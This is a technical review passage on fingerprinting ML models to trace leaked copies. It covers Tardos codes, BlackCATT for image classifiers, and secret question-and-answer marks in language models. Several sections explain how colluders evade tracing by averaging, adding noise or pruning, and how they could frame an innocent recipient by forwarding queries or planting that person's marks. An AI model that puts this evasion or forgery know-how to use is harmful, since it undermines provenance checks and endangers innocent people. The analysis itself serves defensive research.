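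### VectorMark and a million registered keys

In *Beyond Bit Matching*, Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) tested directional fingerprints on a much larger scale. Their system, VectorMark, marks images rather than weights. One neural network adds a recipient's direction to an image, and another recovers a direction from a leaked copy.

If the tracer reads marks from the weights with a matrix, averaging the weights also averages the marks. This is not guaranteed for images, because the network that recovers the direction is not linear. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore train both networks to make an average of marked images resemble a single image marked with the average direction. In short training runs, this raised how often the tracer found all 20 colluders from 23.4% to 65.0%.

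The directions have 1,024 dimensions. If an unmarked image yields a completely random direction, its score $S$ against any recipient follows a known distribution:

$$\frac{1+S}{2}\sim\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{D-1}{2},\frac{D-1}{2}\right).$$

The developer can therefore calculate the threshold for a chosen rate of false accusations, which is 0.148 for a rate of one in a million per recipient. The developer has to divide the acceptable risk among all recipients, so a 1% chance of falsely accusing anyone among a million requires a threshold of about 0.17. Nurlanov and colleagues checked the formula against unmarked images before relying on it.

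With a million registered recipients and ten colluders, VectorMark identified all ten colluders and nobody else in 98.0% of trials. It accused an innocent recipient in 1.1% of trials, close to the intended 1%. The rate of exact identification fell to 52.1% with 15 colluders and 0.7% with 20. Twenty colluders should each score about 0.22, which is only slightly above the threshold, so imperfect recovery can push a score below it. A trial fails if the tracer misses even one colluder.

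Rounding also made tracing less accurate in a separate comparison with ten colluders. The tracer identified the exact coalition in 97.4% of trials with the original values and in 62.4% after rounding them to bits. For another system, ChunkySeal, the rate fell from 44.1% to 0.2%.

Nurlanov and colleagues also found that colluders were harder to find when they took the median of their copies at each pixel, or took each pixel from one of the copies, than when they averaged the copies. In a stronger attack, ten colluders estimated the marks from the differences between their copies and subtracted these estimates from the average. This reduced exact identification to 70.4% at low strength and to zero at full strength, but it also degraded the image. In all of these attacks, the colluders try to hide themselves rather than imitate a chosen recipient's direction.

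### Averaging with added noise

Colluders can hide better if they average their copies and then add random noise. *On the Vulnerability of Digital Fingerprinting Systems to Finite Alphabet Collusion Attacks* (2016) describes this as the best attack of its class on normally distributed fingerprints when the colluders can accept only limited damage.

The noise works because averaging makes the combined mark weaker. The cosine score hides this by dividing by the mark's length, but once there is noise, the tracer has to divide by the length of the mark and the noise together. If the noise is as large as one recipient's original mark, each colluder's score falls from $1/\sqrt K$ to about

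$$\frac{1/K}{\sqrt{1/K+1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(K+1)}}.$$

| Colluders, 10,000 dimensions | Each colluder's score after averaging | After averaging and adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The highest score among 1,000 innocent recipients would also be about 0.03, so 30 colluders are hard to distinguish from innocent people. Liu, Trappe and colleagues get a similar limit from a more careful calculation. They require at least an 80% chance of catching one colluder and at most a 0.1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. With marks of length 10,000 and over a thousand recipients, the tracer can handle about 28 to 30 colluders, depending on the accusation rule.

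Better marks cannot raise this limit by much. Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998) proved in *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks* that if $m$ recipients have normally distributed marks of length $n$, colluders need at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/\ln m}$ copies to have a realistic chance of erasing all their marks. Ergün, Kilian and Kumar (1999) proved in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* that, in a reasonable model of watermarking, on the order of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ copies are enough to defeat any scheme. To withstand twice as many colluders, the developer therefore needs marks roughly four times as long, as with Tardos's code.

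Ergün and colleagues' attack needs very little information about the scheme, so a developer can't prevent it by keeping the method secret. The attack lets colluders escape the tracer, but an innocent recipient's expected score is still zero. The danger to innocent recipients is again that the developer lowers the threshold to catch large coalitions.

### Codes that rely on averaging

The code can be shorter if the developer can count on colluders to average their copies equally. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (Jiang, Wen and Cheng, 2025) gives an example with five recipients and only four marks. Recipient A holds 0110, B 0100, C 0011, D 1001 and E 0000. In this scheme a 0 adds nothing to the file, so the average of each mark is the fraction of colluders who have a 1 for that mark.

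Suppose A, B and C average their copies. The tracer reads $0,\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac13$ and, knowing that at most three people colluded, concludes from the thirds that there were three. No colluder has a 1 in the first position, so D, who does, is innocent. Of the remaining suspects, only C has a 1 in the last position, so C must be guilty. The tracer removes C's share and gets $0,1,\tfrac12,0$ as the average for the other two colluders. Both of them must have a 1 in the second position, which rules out E and leaves A and B.

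This procedure works for any code in which every coalition has a member whose mark differs from every other suspect's at some position. Every binary frameproof code meets this condition, as do codes with weaker requirements, which can serve more recipients with the same number of marks. The tracer can quickly find all the colluders without checking every possible coalition.

The procedure depends on equal shares because the tracer uses the fractions to count the colluders. With real weights, the developer would also have to read the marks precisely enough to tell the fractions apart.

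The weaker codes also don't protect against framing. In the example, B holds 0100 and C holds 0011. If they can set each mark separately, they can write 0 in the last three positions and release 0000, which is E's codeword. Equal averaging would instead give $0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12$ and lead the tracer to B and C.

A developer who reads marks from a model's answers cannot count on averaging. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore consider codes that depend on one type of attack less suitable for these marks, and use Tardos's code instead.

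## Tardos codes in the answers of image classifiers

A developer who can query a stolen model but not see its weights has to read the marks from its answers. In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González did this with a Tardos code on the small classifier of handwritten digits whose weights they also marked. In February 2026, they and three colleagues published BlackCATT, which extends the method to larger networks.

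### One set of triggers for every recipient

In these experiments, the triggers are usually images of random noise, which the developer keeps secret. Every copy learns the same triggers but with its own labels, and those labels form the recipient's codeword. A classifier of the ten digits has ten labels, so each mark in the codeword has ten possible states.

The labels come from a version of Tardos's code for marks with many states. For each trigger, the developer draws a secret probability for every label and then draws each recipient's label with those probabilities. A parameter $\kappa$ controls how uneven the probabilities are. When $\kappa$ is small, one or two labels are common at each trigger and the rest are rare, but when it is large, all the labels are about equally likely.

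Scoring works as it does for bits. With ten equally likely labels, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point.

An earlier scheme gave each recipient separate triggers, so a developer with 100 recipients had to try all 100 sets. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González estimate that finding a single leaker this way takes about 600 queries on average. With shared triggers it takes 18, because each answer is evidence for or against every recipient.

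Each query reveals a trigger image to whoever runs the stolen model. They can record the image, then ignore it in future or retrain the model to give it a random label. To reveal as few triggers as possible, the developer sends them one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In the 2023 experiment, the stopping rule compares how likely each answer's score would be for a colluder and for an innocent recipient. The developer estimates both likelihoods from simulated mergers of six copies. Clearing an unrelated model took an average of 226 or 301 queries, depending on $\kappa$, far more than catching a leaker.

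### When a merged model gives a label that no colluder has

The *violation rate* is the share of triggers on which a merged model breaks the marking assumption by giving a label that no colluder has. If there are $m$ triggers, $y_i$ is the merged model's answer to trigger $i$ and $X_i$ is the set of labels the colluders have there, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}[\,y_i\notin X_i\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is outside the set and 0 otherwise.

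Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained 100 marked copies with 1,000 triggers. Marking the answers reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.52%. They then averaged the weights of randomly chosen copies and measured the violation rate. They also tested the effect of colluders fine-tuning the averaged model on ordinary digits or pruning it by setting 80% of the weights in its filters to zero.

| Violation rate | No further attack | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
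|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Two copies averaged | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six copies averaged | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

Chance inflates the figures for six copies. With ten equally common labels, a model that answered the triggers at random would still give some colluder's label 47% of the time if there were six colluders, but only 19% of the time if there were two.

Even so, the tracer caught at least one colluder in every trial. This is not very surprising, because a violation lowers a colluder's score only slightly. Suppose two colluders' merged model picks between their labels at random, and all ten labels are equally common. Each colluder's score then rises by an average of 1.5 points per query. If 31.7% of the answers are violations, it still rises by about 0.9, so the tracer just needs more queries.

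Tracing failed unless all the copies started from the same initial weights. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suspect that copies with different starting weights memorise the triggers through features too different to survive averaging. The choice of triggers also mattered. If the triggers were ordinary pictures of digits, the merged model tended to revert to the correct digit, whatever labels the colluders' copies had learned. Mixing 10% noise into ordinary pictures was a workable compromise, since the pictures still did not look suspicious.

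### Why plain training fails when copies are averaged

A copy can answer every trigger correctly and still lose its marks when someone averages it with another copy. Suppose one copy has a neuron that recognises a certain trigger and adds 6 points to "cat", while another copy has a different neuron that adds 6 points to "dog" for the same trigger. In both copies, ordinary processing of the image also adds 4 points to "frog". Each copy gives its assigned label, because 6 is more than 4. In a simplified average of the two, "cat" and "dog" get 3 points each and "frog" still gets 4, so the merged model answers "frog", a label that neither colluder's copy gives.

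Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González moved the digit classifier to federated learning in 2024. The 100 participants' copies learned their trigger labels almost perfectly. Yet when two participants averaged their copies, the tracer missed both of them in 497 of 500 trials, and when six did so, it missed all six in every trial. Even a single participant could usually escape by fine-tuning (84.2% of trials) or pruning (71.8%).

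The cause seems to be that very few neurons responded to the triggers. In federated learning, every copy keeps receiving updates based on other participants' training, and these disturb the neurons that matter for the main task. The triggers may then be memorised by a few weak neurons that play little part in that task. To spread the memorisation over more neurons, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training so that the network can't depend on any single neuron. With dropout, the tracer found a colluder in every trial. Accusing a given member of a coalition of six took 97 queries on average, even after pruning.

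Dropout had little effect on the deeper networks that BlackCATT uses. On these networks, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging two copies damaged the trigger labels more than any other modification they compared, while the merged model stayed accurate on its main task.

### Training on simulated mergers

BlackCATT tests mergers during training. The server that coordinates federated learning has every participant's copy, so it can average any two of them and see what the result would answer. At each marking step, it merges participant $j$'s copy with those of five randomly chosen participants, one at a time, and adds the following penalty to the training of $j$'s copy:

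$$\sum_m \min\left(\mathrm{CE}\left(W_j,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\right),\ \mathrm{CE}\left(W_m,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta_j$ and $\theta_m$ are the two copies' weights, $W_j$ and $W_m$ are the triggers with each participant's labels, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far a model's answers are from the intended labels. Taking the smaller of the two values means the merged model can follow either participant's labels, whichever are closer to its answers. In the frog example, this training would strengthen "cat" or "dog" until one of them scored higher than "frog" even after averaging.

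The server also changes the triggers. In each round, it shifts every pixel by one brightness level in the direction that helps all the copies give their assigned labels, up to 64 levels in total. This makes the noise images easier to tell apart, so the copies can give their assigned labels with smaller differences between them. The marks took much longer to learn without this step. When the simulated mergers were left out instead, the copies still learned quickly, but their marks survived averaging less well.

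Some networks, such as ResNet18, need a further correction because they use batch normalisation, which rescales signals based on their typical values. As the marked copies drift apart, those values stop matching and the participants' updates no longer combine well. To correct this, BlackCATT+FR penalises copies whose answers to 500 unrelated pictures differ from those of the average copy. The pictures can be almost anything, and the default set consists of paintings.

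Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections, which have 10 and 100 kinds of object. They used 250 triggers and usually 20 participants, but also tested 40 and 60. Marking took longer with more participants but still worked.

Participants in federated learning receive the model at every stage, so they can leak an early version that is nearly as good as the final one. The table gives the share of 100 random coalitions in which the tracer, using the final triggers, missed every colluder.

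| Leaked model | Training round | Accuracy | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

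Five colluders with ResNet18 who wait 1,000 fewer rounds lose less than one percentage point of accuracy and escape in 39% of cases. The developer can respond by keeping old versions of the triggers. The tracer misses only 13% of these coalitions when it uses the triggers from round 500. But each set of triggers the developer tries gives an innocent recipient another chance to match by accident.

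Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also let the colluders prune the merged model and then fine-tune it on all their data. Stronger pruning hid more colluders but made the model less accurate. The scheme was still likely to catch at least one colluder in coalitions of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. The marking mostly worked as well when colluders took whole layers from different copies instead of averaging the copies, although training had simulated only averaging.

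### How often the tracer accused someone innocent

Violations of the marking assumption help colluders escape, but they don't weaken Tardos's bound on false accusations, as both *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) and *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* note. The bound depends on the recovered word being independent of innocent recipients' codewords.

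To set the accusation threshold, the classifier experiments use a bound that Škorić and Oosterwijk give in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*. After $t$ queries, the probability that an innocent recipient's score $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $Z$ is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{Z^2}{2t+2Z/(3\sqrt{\tau})}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that the developer allows any label to have. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and solves for $Z$. For the CIFAR-100 classifier after 250 queries, a rate of one in a million gives a threshold of about 313 points. An innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of only about 16.

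In BlackCATT's main experiments, which permitted a false-accusation rate of one in a million, the tracer never accused anyone innocent. This doesn't confirm that the rate is so low, because even 3,000 trials without a false accusation would only show that it is probably below one in a thousand. To see some errors, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a permitted rate of 0.1, which lowers the CIFAR-100 threshold to about 66 points.

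The BlackCATT experiments tested for two kinds of false accusation. The first was accusing someone outside the coalition that leaked a model. This test used all the copies trained with BlackCATT and BlackCATT+FR, with 100 random coalitions in each experiment with 20 participants and 500 in each with 40 or 60. The second was accusing any participant of leaking a model that carried no marks. This test treated 250 ResNet18 models, trained on CIFAR-100 without marks, as suspected leaks from a system with 60 participants.

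| False accusations at a permitted rate of 0.1 | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak, 20 participants | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Real leak, 40 participants | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Real leak, 60 participants | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

For the unrelated models, the rate was 8.4%, or 21 of 250.

The rates for real leaks are probably lower because a colluder's score usually passes the threshold first, not because innocent recipients had lower scores. A colluder's score rises quickly when the leaked copy contains that colluder's marks, and if several people pass the threshold at once, the test counts only the one with the highest score. An innocent recipient is therefore more likely to be accused when the colluders' marks are weak. The unrelated models contain no colluder's marks, so they give a better idea of how safe the threshold is.

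All 250 unrelated models were tested with the same codebook and triggers. Networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs, are likely to share some tendencies in how they label noise. If one participant's labels happened to match those tendencies, many of the 21 accusations could have been against that person.

The formula also covers only one recipient after a fixed number of queries. A developer who checks 60 recipients after each of 250 queries makes 15,000 comparisons. If the formula limits the chance of a false accusation to one in a million per comparison, it guarantees only that the chance of accusing anyone innocent is at most 1.5% overall. The true chance should be much lower, because each recipient's score changes little from one query to the next and the bound is cautious. But someone presenting the evidence in court should not say that the whole investigation had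 a one-in-a-million chance of error.

### Accusations against the same people

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found one setting that led to false accusations, $\kappa=100$. This value had worked best in the 2023 experiment. It makes all labels about equally likely, which helps the tracer when the merged model behaves like a majority vote. In BlackCATT, however, using it led the tracer to falsely accuse specific participants at a non-negligible rate in certain cases. This happened particularly with VGG16, when the colluders heavily pruned the merged model and then retrained it, which removed most of the marks and restored the network's ordinary tendencies. BlackCATT therefore uses $\kappa=0.5$.

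The theory already gave reasons to be wary of large values. Simone and Škorić showed that when $\kappa$ is above one half, colluders can lower their combined score by choosing labels that few of them have. With $q$ labels, their formula says that this works on average if the share of colluders with the chosen label is less than

$$\frac{\kappa-\tfrac12}{\kappa q-1}.$$

For $\kappa=100$ and ten labels, this is just under one in ten, so it takes at least eleven colluders, more than the experiments were designed for. It also explains how guilty participants escape, but not why the tracer would keep accusing the same innocent ones.

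A more likely cause is that the triggers were not independent of the labels. BlackCATT adjusts each trigger to make every copy more likely to give its assigned label, including the copies of people who will never collude. Suppose that five of 20 participants have the label "frog" for some trigger. The adjustments may make this trigger look slightly more like a frog, and a network that has lost its marks may then classify it as one. This answer raises the accusation scores of all five participants. If this happens often enough to one participant, the tracer will accuse that person whichever coalition leaked the model.

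This would also help to explain why $\kappa$ matters. With $\kappa=0.5$, a label shared by many participants is usually one that the developer had made likely. If its probability was 0.6, a match adds only 0.8 points. With $\kappa=100$, five of 20 participants can share a label by luck even though its probability was about 0.1, and each of them gains 3 points. An answer that the trigger encouraged then counts as strong evidence. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

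Innocent participants' labels can reach the colluders' copies in other ways. In federated learning, participants train copies that contain their own marks, so the updates they send back may carry traces of those marks to everybody else. BlackCATT also simulates mergers during training, which makes the training of one participant's copy depend on the labels of the participants whose copies the server merges with it.

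In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) put Tardos codes into classifiers' weights and internal features, and calculate a separate bound on false accusations for each word that the tracer recovers. The bound does not require reading errors to be independent of one another, but it does require each innocent recipient's marks to be as random as when the developer drew them, even once the tracer knows the recovered word and the secret probabilities. They acknowledge that passing the calculation does not prove that this condition holds.

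The results on merged classifiers are nevertheless encouraging. One test used ResNet-18 networks with ten recipients and averaged every pair of copies from each of 16 training runs. The tracer named a colluder in 712 of the 720 pairs and never accused an innocent recipient. It also accused no innocent recipients in a separate test with coalitions of two to eight. A code of the kind used in DeepMarks accused innocent recipients in half of the coalitions, and in 58% of those small enough for it to handle in theory. That code requires the marks to be read exactly, while Tardos's score can tolerate some reading errors.

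The tests of BlackCATT at a permitted error rate of 0.1 suggest that independence is a reasonable approximation with up to 60 participants and $\kappa=0.5$. They provide little evidence about much lower error rates, because a slight dependence between triggers and labels could go undetected at a rate of one in ten and still cause most of the errors at one in a million.

### What a coalition could do to frame someone

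The coalitions in these experiments averaged copies, mixed layers, pruned and fine-tuned to avoid being traced, and none tried to frame anyone. The measured rates therefore cover only accidental false accusations.

Colluders who don't know the triggers would find framing difficult, because they can't see which labels their own copies or a victim's copy give to them. If they do learn the triggers, they can retrain the merged model to give any label they like, even where all their copies agree, which the marking assumption rules out. A frameproof code would not prevent this, since its guarantee depends on that assumption.

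Someone under investigation can learn the triggers by recording the queries. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González discuss this as a way to destroy evidence, but it could also help someone fabricate evidence. Every recipient's copy responds to the same triggers, so if an innocent recipient offers the model as a public service, anybody who has the triggers can send them to that service, record the recipient's labels and train the stolen model to give the same ones. With ten equally likely labels and the settings of the digit experiments, the threshold formula implies that only about 19 matching answers in a row are enough to accuse someone at a permitted false-accusation rate of one in a million.

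Using fresh triggers for each investigation would defeat this attack, and a larger set of triggers leaves more in reserve. But whoever runs the stolen model may recognise even a fresh trigger, because pure noise is an unusual input for a photograph classifier. They could forward every such query to the innocent recipient's service and return its answer. The developer would then unknowingly read the innocent recipient's marks. BlackCATT can start from natural pictures instead, which are harder to spot, but this version was slightly less accurate and violated the marking assumption more often.

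The 2023 scheme has a safeguard against such forgeries, although its designers added it to find the remaining colluders. They treat the answers as grounds for demanding access to the suspect model, then read a separate set of marks from its weights. If somebody had forwarded the triggers or retrained the model on a victim's labels, the marks in the weights should still identify the colluders. A developer who accuses someone from the answers alone lacks this check.

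## Secret question-and-answer marks in language models

A developer can mark a language model's answers much as it would a classifier's, using a secret question as the trigger instead of a noise image. The developer trains the copy to give an unusual answer to that question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Anshul Nasery, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues embedded thousands of these pairs in a single model. They also proposed giving each recipient's copy a different random selection of pairs, so that each pair serves as one mark.

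They wanted so many marks partly because each query to a suspect service reveals one, as with image triggers. Coalitions further increase the number needed.

### Answers that are unusual but plausible

Pairing ordinary English questions with random answers makes the model noticeably worse after about 256 marks. Questions made of random tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) do less damage, but a host can easily recognise them and refuse to answer.

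The researchers instead choose answers that the unmarked model already gives some probability. For each question, they rank the possible first tokens of the answer from most to least likely, skip the top group that holds most of the probability, and pick at random from the few tokens that come next. They call this Perinucleus sampling, because the top group is known as the nucleus. Asked what to take on a picnic, a marked copy might begin with "binoculars" instead of "sandwiches". For a longer answer, the model continues with whatever is most likely after that first token.

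The choice of answers made a large difference when Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, carried 1,024 marks. In the table below, the second column shows the average score on standard benchmarks, and the third shows the share of marks that survived further training on ordinary instructions.

| Answers and training method | Benchmark score | Marks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 43.5 | 39.8% |
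| Random answers, with training that limits forgetting | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus answers | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus answers, with training that limits forgetting | 61.1 | 77% |

The same model could hold 24,576 marks without a significant loss of quality, while earlier work had stopped at about 100. But each mark becomes more fragile as more are added, and with 8,192 marks, a little over 60% survived further training.

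Plausible answers are also weaker evidence. If the developer picks an answer at random from three candidates, an unrelated model could match it by luck up to a third of the time, so an accusation has to rest on many matches.

In *CLMTracing*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) mark models that write code. A patterned string followed by "MODELWATERMARK" makes the marked model output a meaningless string such as "giwhabbfne". The developer can choose a different output string for each user. Zhang, He and colleagues accept a single match as confirmation because no unmarked model would produce that string by accident.

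### What colluders may do with several copies

The coalition analysis in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* covers colluders who combine their models' answers rather than their weights. They run every query through all their copies and compare the answers. When the copies disagree, they might return the majority answer, return the minority answer or refuse to reply.

The colluders face one restriction, called *unanimous response*. If all their copies give the same answer, the coalition must give it too. This is the marking assumption for marks with two states, where each recipient's copy gives either the unusual answer or the ordinary one. A refusal corresponds to an unreadable mark.

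The developer creates $M$ marks and puts each one in each recipient's copy independently with probability $p$. New recipients can therefore receive copies at any time without changes to the old ones. To trace a leak, the developer asks the suspect model all $M$ questions. Each time it gives the unusual answer, every recipient whose copy has that mark gains a point, and the developer names the recipient with the highest total.

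If a single recipient leaks an undamaged copy, that recipient scores about $Mp$, while everyone else scores about $Mp^2$. With $c$ colluders under unanimous response, the coalition can give an unusual answer only if at least one member has it. Each such answer therefore raises the colluders' average score by at least $1/c$ and an innocent recipient's score by $p$ on average, so the expected gap between them widens as long as $p$ is below $1/c$.

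The colluders could try to give no unusual answers at all, but they can't avoid it when all of them have the same mark. That happens with probability $p^c$, which shrinks quickly as the coalition grows. The developer therefore needs a great many marks. The researchers prove that

$$M=O\!\left(2^c\,c^{\,c+1}\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

marks are enough for the tracer to name a colluder with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of recipients.

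If the unspecified constant is one, a scheme with 2,048 recipients and a 1% chance of failure needs about 7,900 marks for coalitions of three, 200,000 for four and six million for five. The researchers accept this growth because a coalition of $c$ has to run $c$ models to answer each query, so large coalitions need a lot of computation. A coalition that merges its models' weights avoids the extra computation because it then runs only one model.

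Tardos's code would scale much better. For 1,000 recipients and coalitions of five, even with his original constants, it needs only 30,000 marks. Each recipient's model would carry about half of them, or 15,000, and Llama-3.1-8B held at least that many. The developer would have to vary $p$ from mark to mark and change the scoring, but the assumption about colluders would be the same.

The researchers tested coalitions of three among 2,048 recipients, with $p=0.243$, using the three simple strategies and a stronger one from their proof. With more than 2,048 marks, or about 500 per copy, the tracer almost always named a colluder.

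### When the highest score belongs to an innocent recipient

The theorem about catching colluders also limits false accusations. The tracer always names exactly one recipient, so if it doesn't name a colluder, it names an innocent recipient. With at most $c$ colluders and unanimous response, the probability of a false accusation is at most $\delta$.

The protection disappears if the coalition is larger than the developer planned for. Suppose five recipients collude against the system with 2,048 marks and $p=0.243$. When one copy disagrees with the other four, they give that copy's answer, and when the copies split three to two, they refuse. Most of the unusual answers they give belong to only one of them. Each of those adds 0.2 points to the colluders' average score but 0.243 to the average innocent recipient's. In total, the colluders average about 165 points and the innocent recipients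 about 199. The highest innocent score would be around 240, so the tracer would almost always accuse an innocent recipient.

Tardos's code doesn't have this problem, and a small change to the scoring would remove it here. The suspect model gives about 819 unusual answers in this example, and an innocent recipient should match about 24.3% of them, or 199. If the tracer accuses only recipients who score above about 260, the chance of accusing anyone innocent is below 1%, whatever the size of the coalition, but the five colluders would escape.

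A threshold is also necessary because a suspect model may not be a leaked copy. If an unrelated model gives three of the unusual answers by chance, about 29 of the 2,048 recipients will have all three marks and share the highest score.

Unanimous response is doubtful when a host is trying to escape detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a single host could evade verification almost completely under most of ten recent schemes, including Perinucleus marks, while keeping the model useful. This mainly helps guilty recipients, but a tracer who names the highest scorer after only a few answers may easily accuse the wrong person.

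### Tests of merged language models

Several researchers have tested whether secret questions still work after someone merges a marked model with another one. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used short natural phrases, such as "MODEL OWNER" with the answer "MICROSOFT". They inserted these by calculating a small change to selected weights that produces the answer and disturbs the model's other knowledge as little as possible. They then merged a marked LLaMA2-7B with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an unmarked version trained for conversation. The table gives the share of marks that still worked for *FPEdit* and two older methods.

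| Marked model's share of the mixture | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Instructional Fingerprint (scrambled text as questions) | 60% | 31% | 25% |
| UTF (tokens the model rarely saw in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

UTF's marks survive well, but a host can easily detect its questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the marks last because the unmarked model barely uses the weights that store them.

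*CTCC* (2025) spreads the secret question over two turns of a conversation. For example, a user first claims to dislike drinking water and later mentions having drunk three bottles. The model learns to respond to such contradictions with a fixed answer. In mergers with WizardMath-7B, a version of LLaMA2 trained for mathematics, these marks became less reliable as the marked model's share fell. An older method, HashChain, failed even when the marked model made up 80% of the mixture.

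Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, got the best results in mergers with WizardMath-7B, scoring near 100% for every merging method and proportion tested. They train the model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families, then check whether it can continue them. Their score is the chance that the model's continuation of one of these texts is closer to the original than its continuation of an unrelated text. A score near 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model reproduces nearly all the texts. Guessing would give 50%, and an unmarked LLaMA2 scored 55%.

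All of these tests mix a marked model with an unmarked one, as does *EditMF* (2025), which uses the marked model's clean counterpart. Two recipients merging their copies would be mixing two marked models. Each copy would normally make up half of the mixture, a smaller share than any in the FPEdit test. But the copies would differ only in their marks, while LLaMA2-7B-Chat and WizardMath-7B have had a lot of other training that could interfere.

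More importantly, these tests show what happens to marks that only one party has, which the theory already allows colluders to erase. Mixing in an unmarked model doesn't test whether the marks that both recipients share survive, which the developer depends on, or whether the merged model produces unusual answers that neither copy gave, which could implicate an innocent recipient.

Merging two copies could erase the marks they share if each copy stores them in different weights. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues had to train image classifiers in a way that prevented this. Marks that the developer calculates and inserts directly, as in FPEdit, may be less vulnerable, because the same mark should change similar weights in each copy. No experiment appears to have tested this by merging two recipients' copies of a language model.

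Some fingerprints survive merging but can't trace recipients. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compared how models internally represent harmful and harmless requests, and identified the original model family for all 76 modified models they tested, including merged ones. But every recipient's copy would come from the same family, so this method can't tell recipients apart.

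### Planting another recipient's answers

As with image classifiers, colluders can forward queries to an innocent recipient's public service, but here they don't have to recognise the secret questions. For example, three colluders can follow the unanimous-response rule by running each query through their own copies, then returning the shared answer if all three agree and the victim's reply if they don't.

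With 2,048 marks and $p=0.243$, the victim has about 498 marks, and the colluders together have about 282 of those. The coalition's service gives the answers for all 282. The victim scores about 282, each colluder about 143 and other recipients about 74, so the tracer accuses the victim. The theorem doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the colluders' choices don't depend on which marks an innocent recipient has.

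A careful tracer would notice that three other people also have unusually high scores. The tracer might also be suspicious that 43% of the victim's marks are missing, but further training can erase a similar share from a copy that did leak. The attack fails if the developer can obtain the weights behind the service, because each colluder's copy, tested on its own, still gives all the unusual answers assigned to that colluder.

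Colluders who know the victim's questions and answers can do better by training a model to give those answers, because the weights would then support the false accusation as well. Suppose they merge their three copies, lose every mark except the 29 or so that all three share, and then plant all 498 of the victim's marks. The victim scores about 498, and each colluder still scores about 143. Other recipients average about 126, and the highest of them reaches about 160, so the colluders no longer stand out.

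This breaks unanimous response, since the model gives answers that none of the colluders' copies gave. But it may take very little work. Wang and colleagues inserted ten marks into LLaMA2-7B in under two minutes on one graphics processor. In CLMTracing, where one match is enough, a colluder would need to plant only one answer.

So the victim's safety depends on keeping the list secret. Earlier investigations could leak part of the list, as with image triggers, unless the developer uses new questions each time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know the marks.

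Searches up to December 2026 found no published test in which anyone deliberately framed a recipient using language-model weights. Such tests exist for audio. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026), colluders try to match the identity of a chosen outsider. The nearest work on language models is *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), which is about services that tune one model so that an auditor mistakes it for another.

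Without such tests, a developer should be slow to accuse anyone based on a model's answers alone. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their ordinary responses, recommends that anyone making a consequential accusation have supporting documents or evidence from the weights, and that the accused have a way to contest the accusation. If the colluders may have planted the victim's marks, evidence from the weights is not enough, and the developer also needs records of who could have seen the list.

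## Diffusion models built to break when copies are combined

A tracer trying to identify who made a merged model can accuse the wrong person. In June 2026, Fei and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this problem for image generators. Each recipient's copy works normally alone, but a model averaged from two copies produces ruined images, so colluders have no merged model worth leaking.

They prefer prevention to tracing because a tracing code only helps after a leak and may need more marks than an image generator can carry. The second reason is sound for Tardos's code, which would need about 270 marks to protect 10,000 recipients against pairs of colluders at a 1% error rate, while the paper's own fingerprints have 48 bits.

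### A fingerprint in every image

The system is for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These first build a compressed version of an image, then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Near the end of the decoder, Fei and colleagues insert a small module with 128 internal channels. If $x$ is the module's input, its output is

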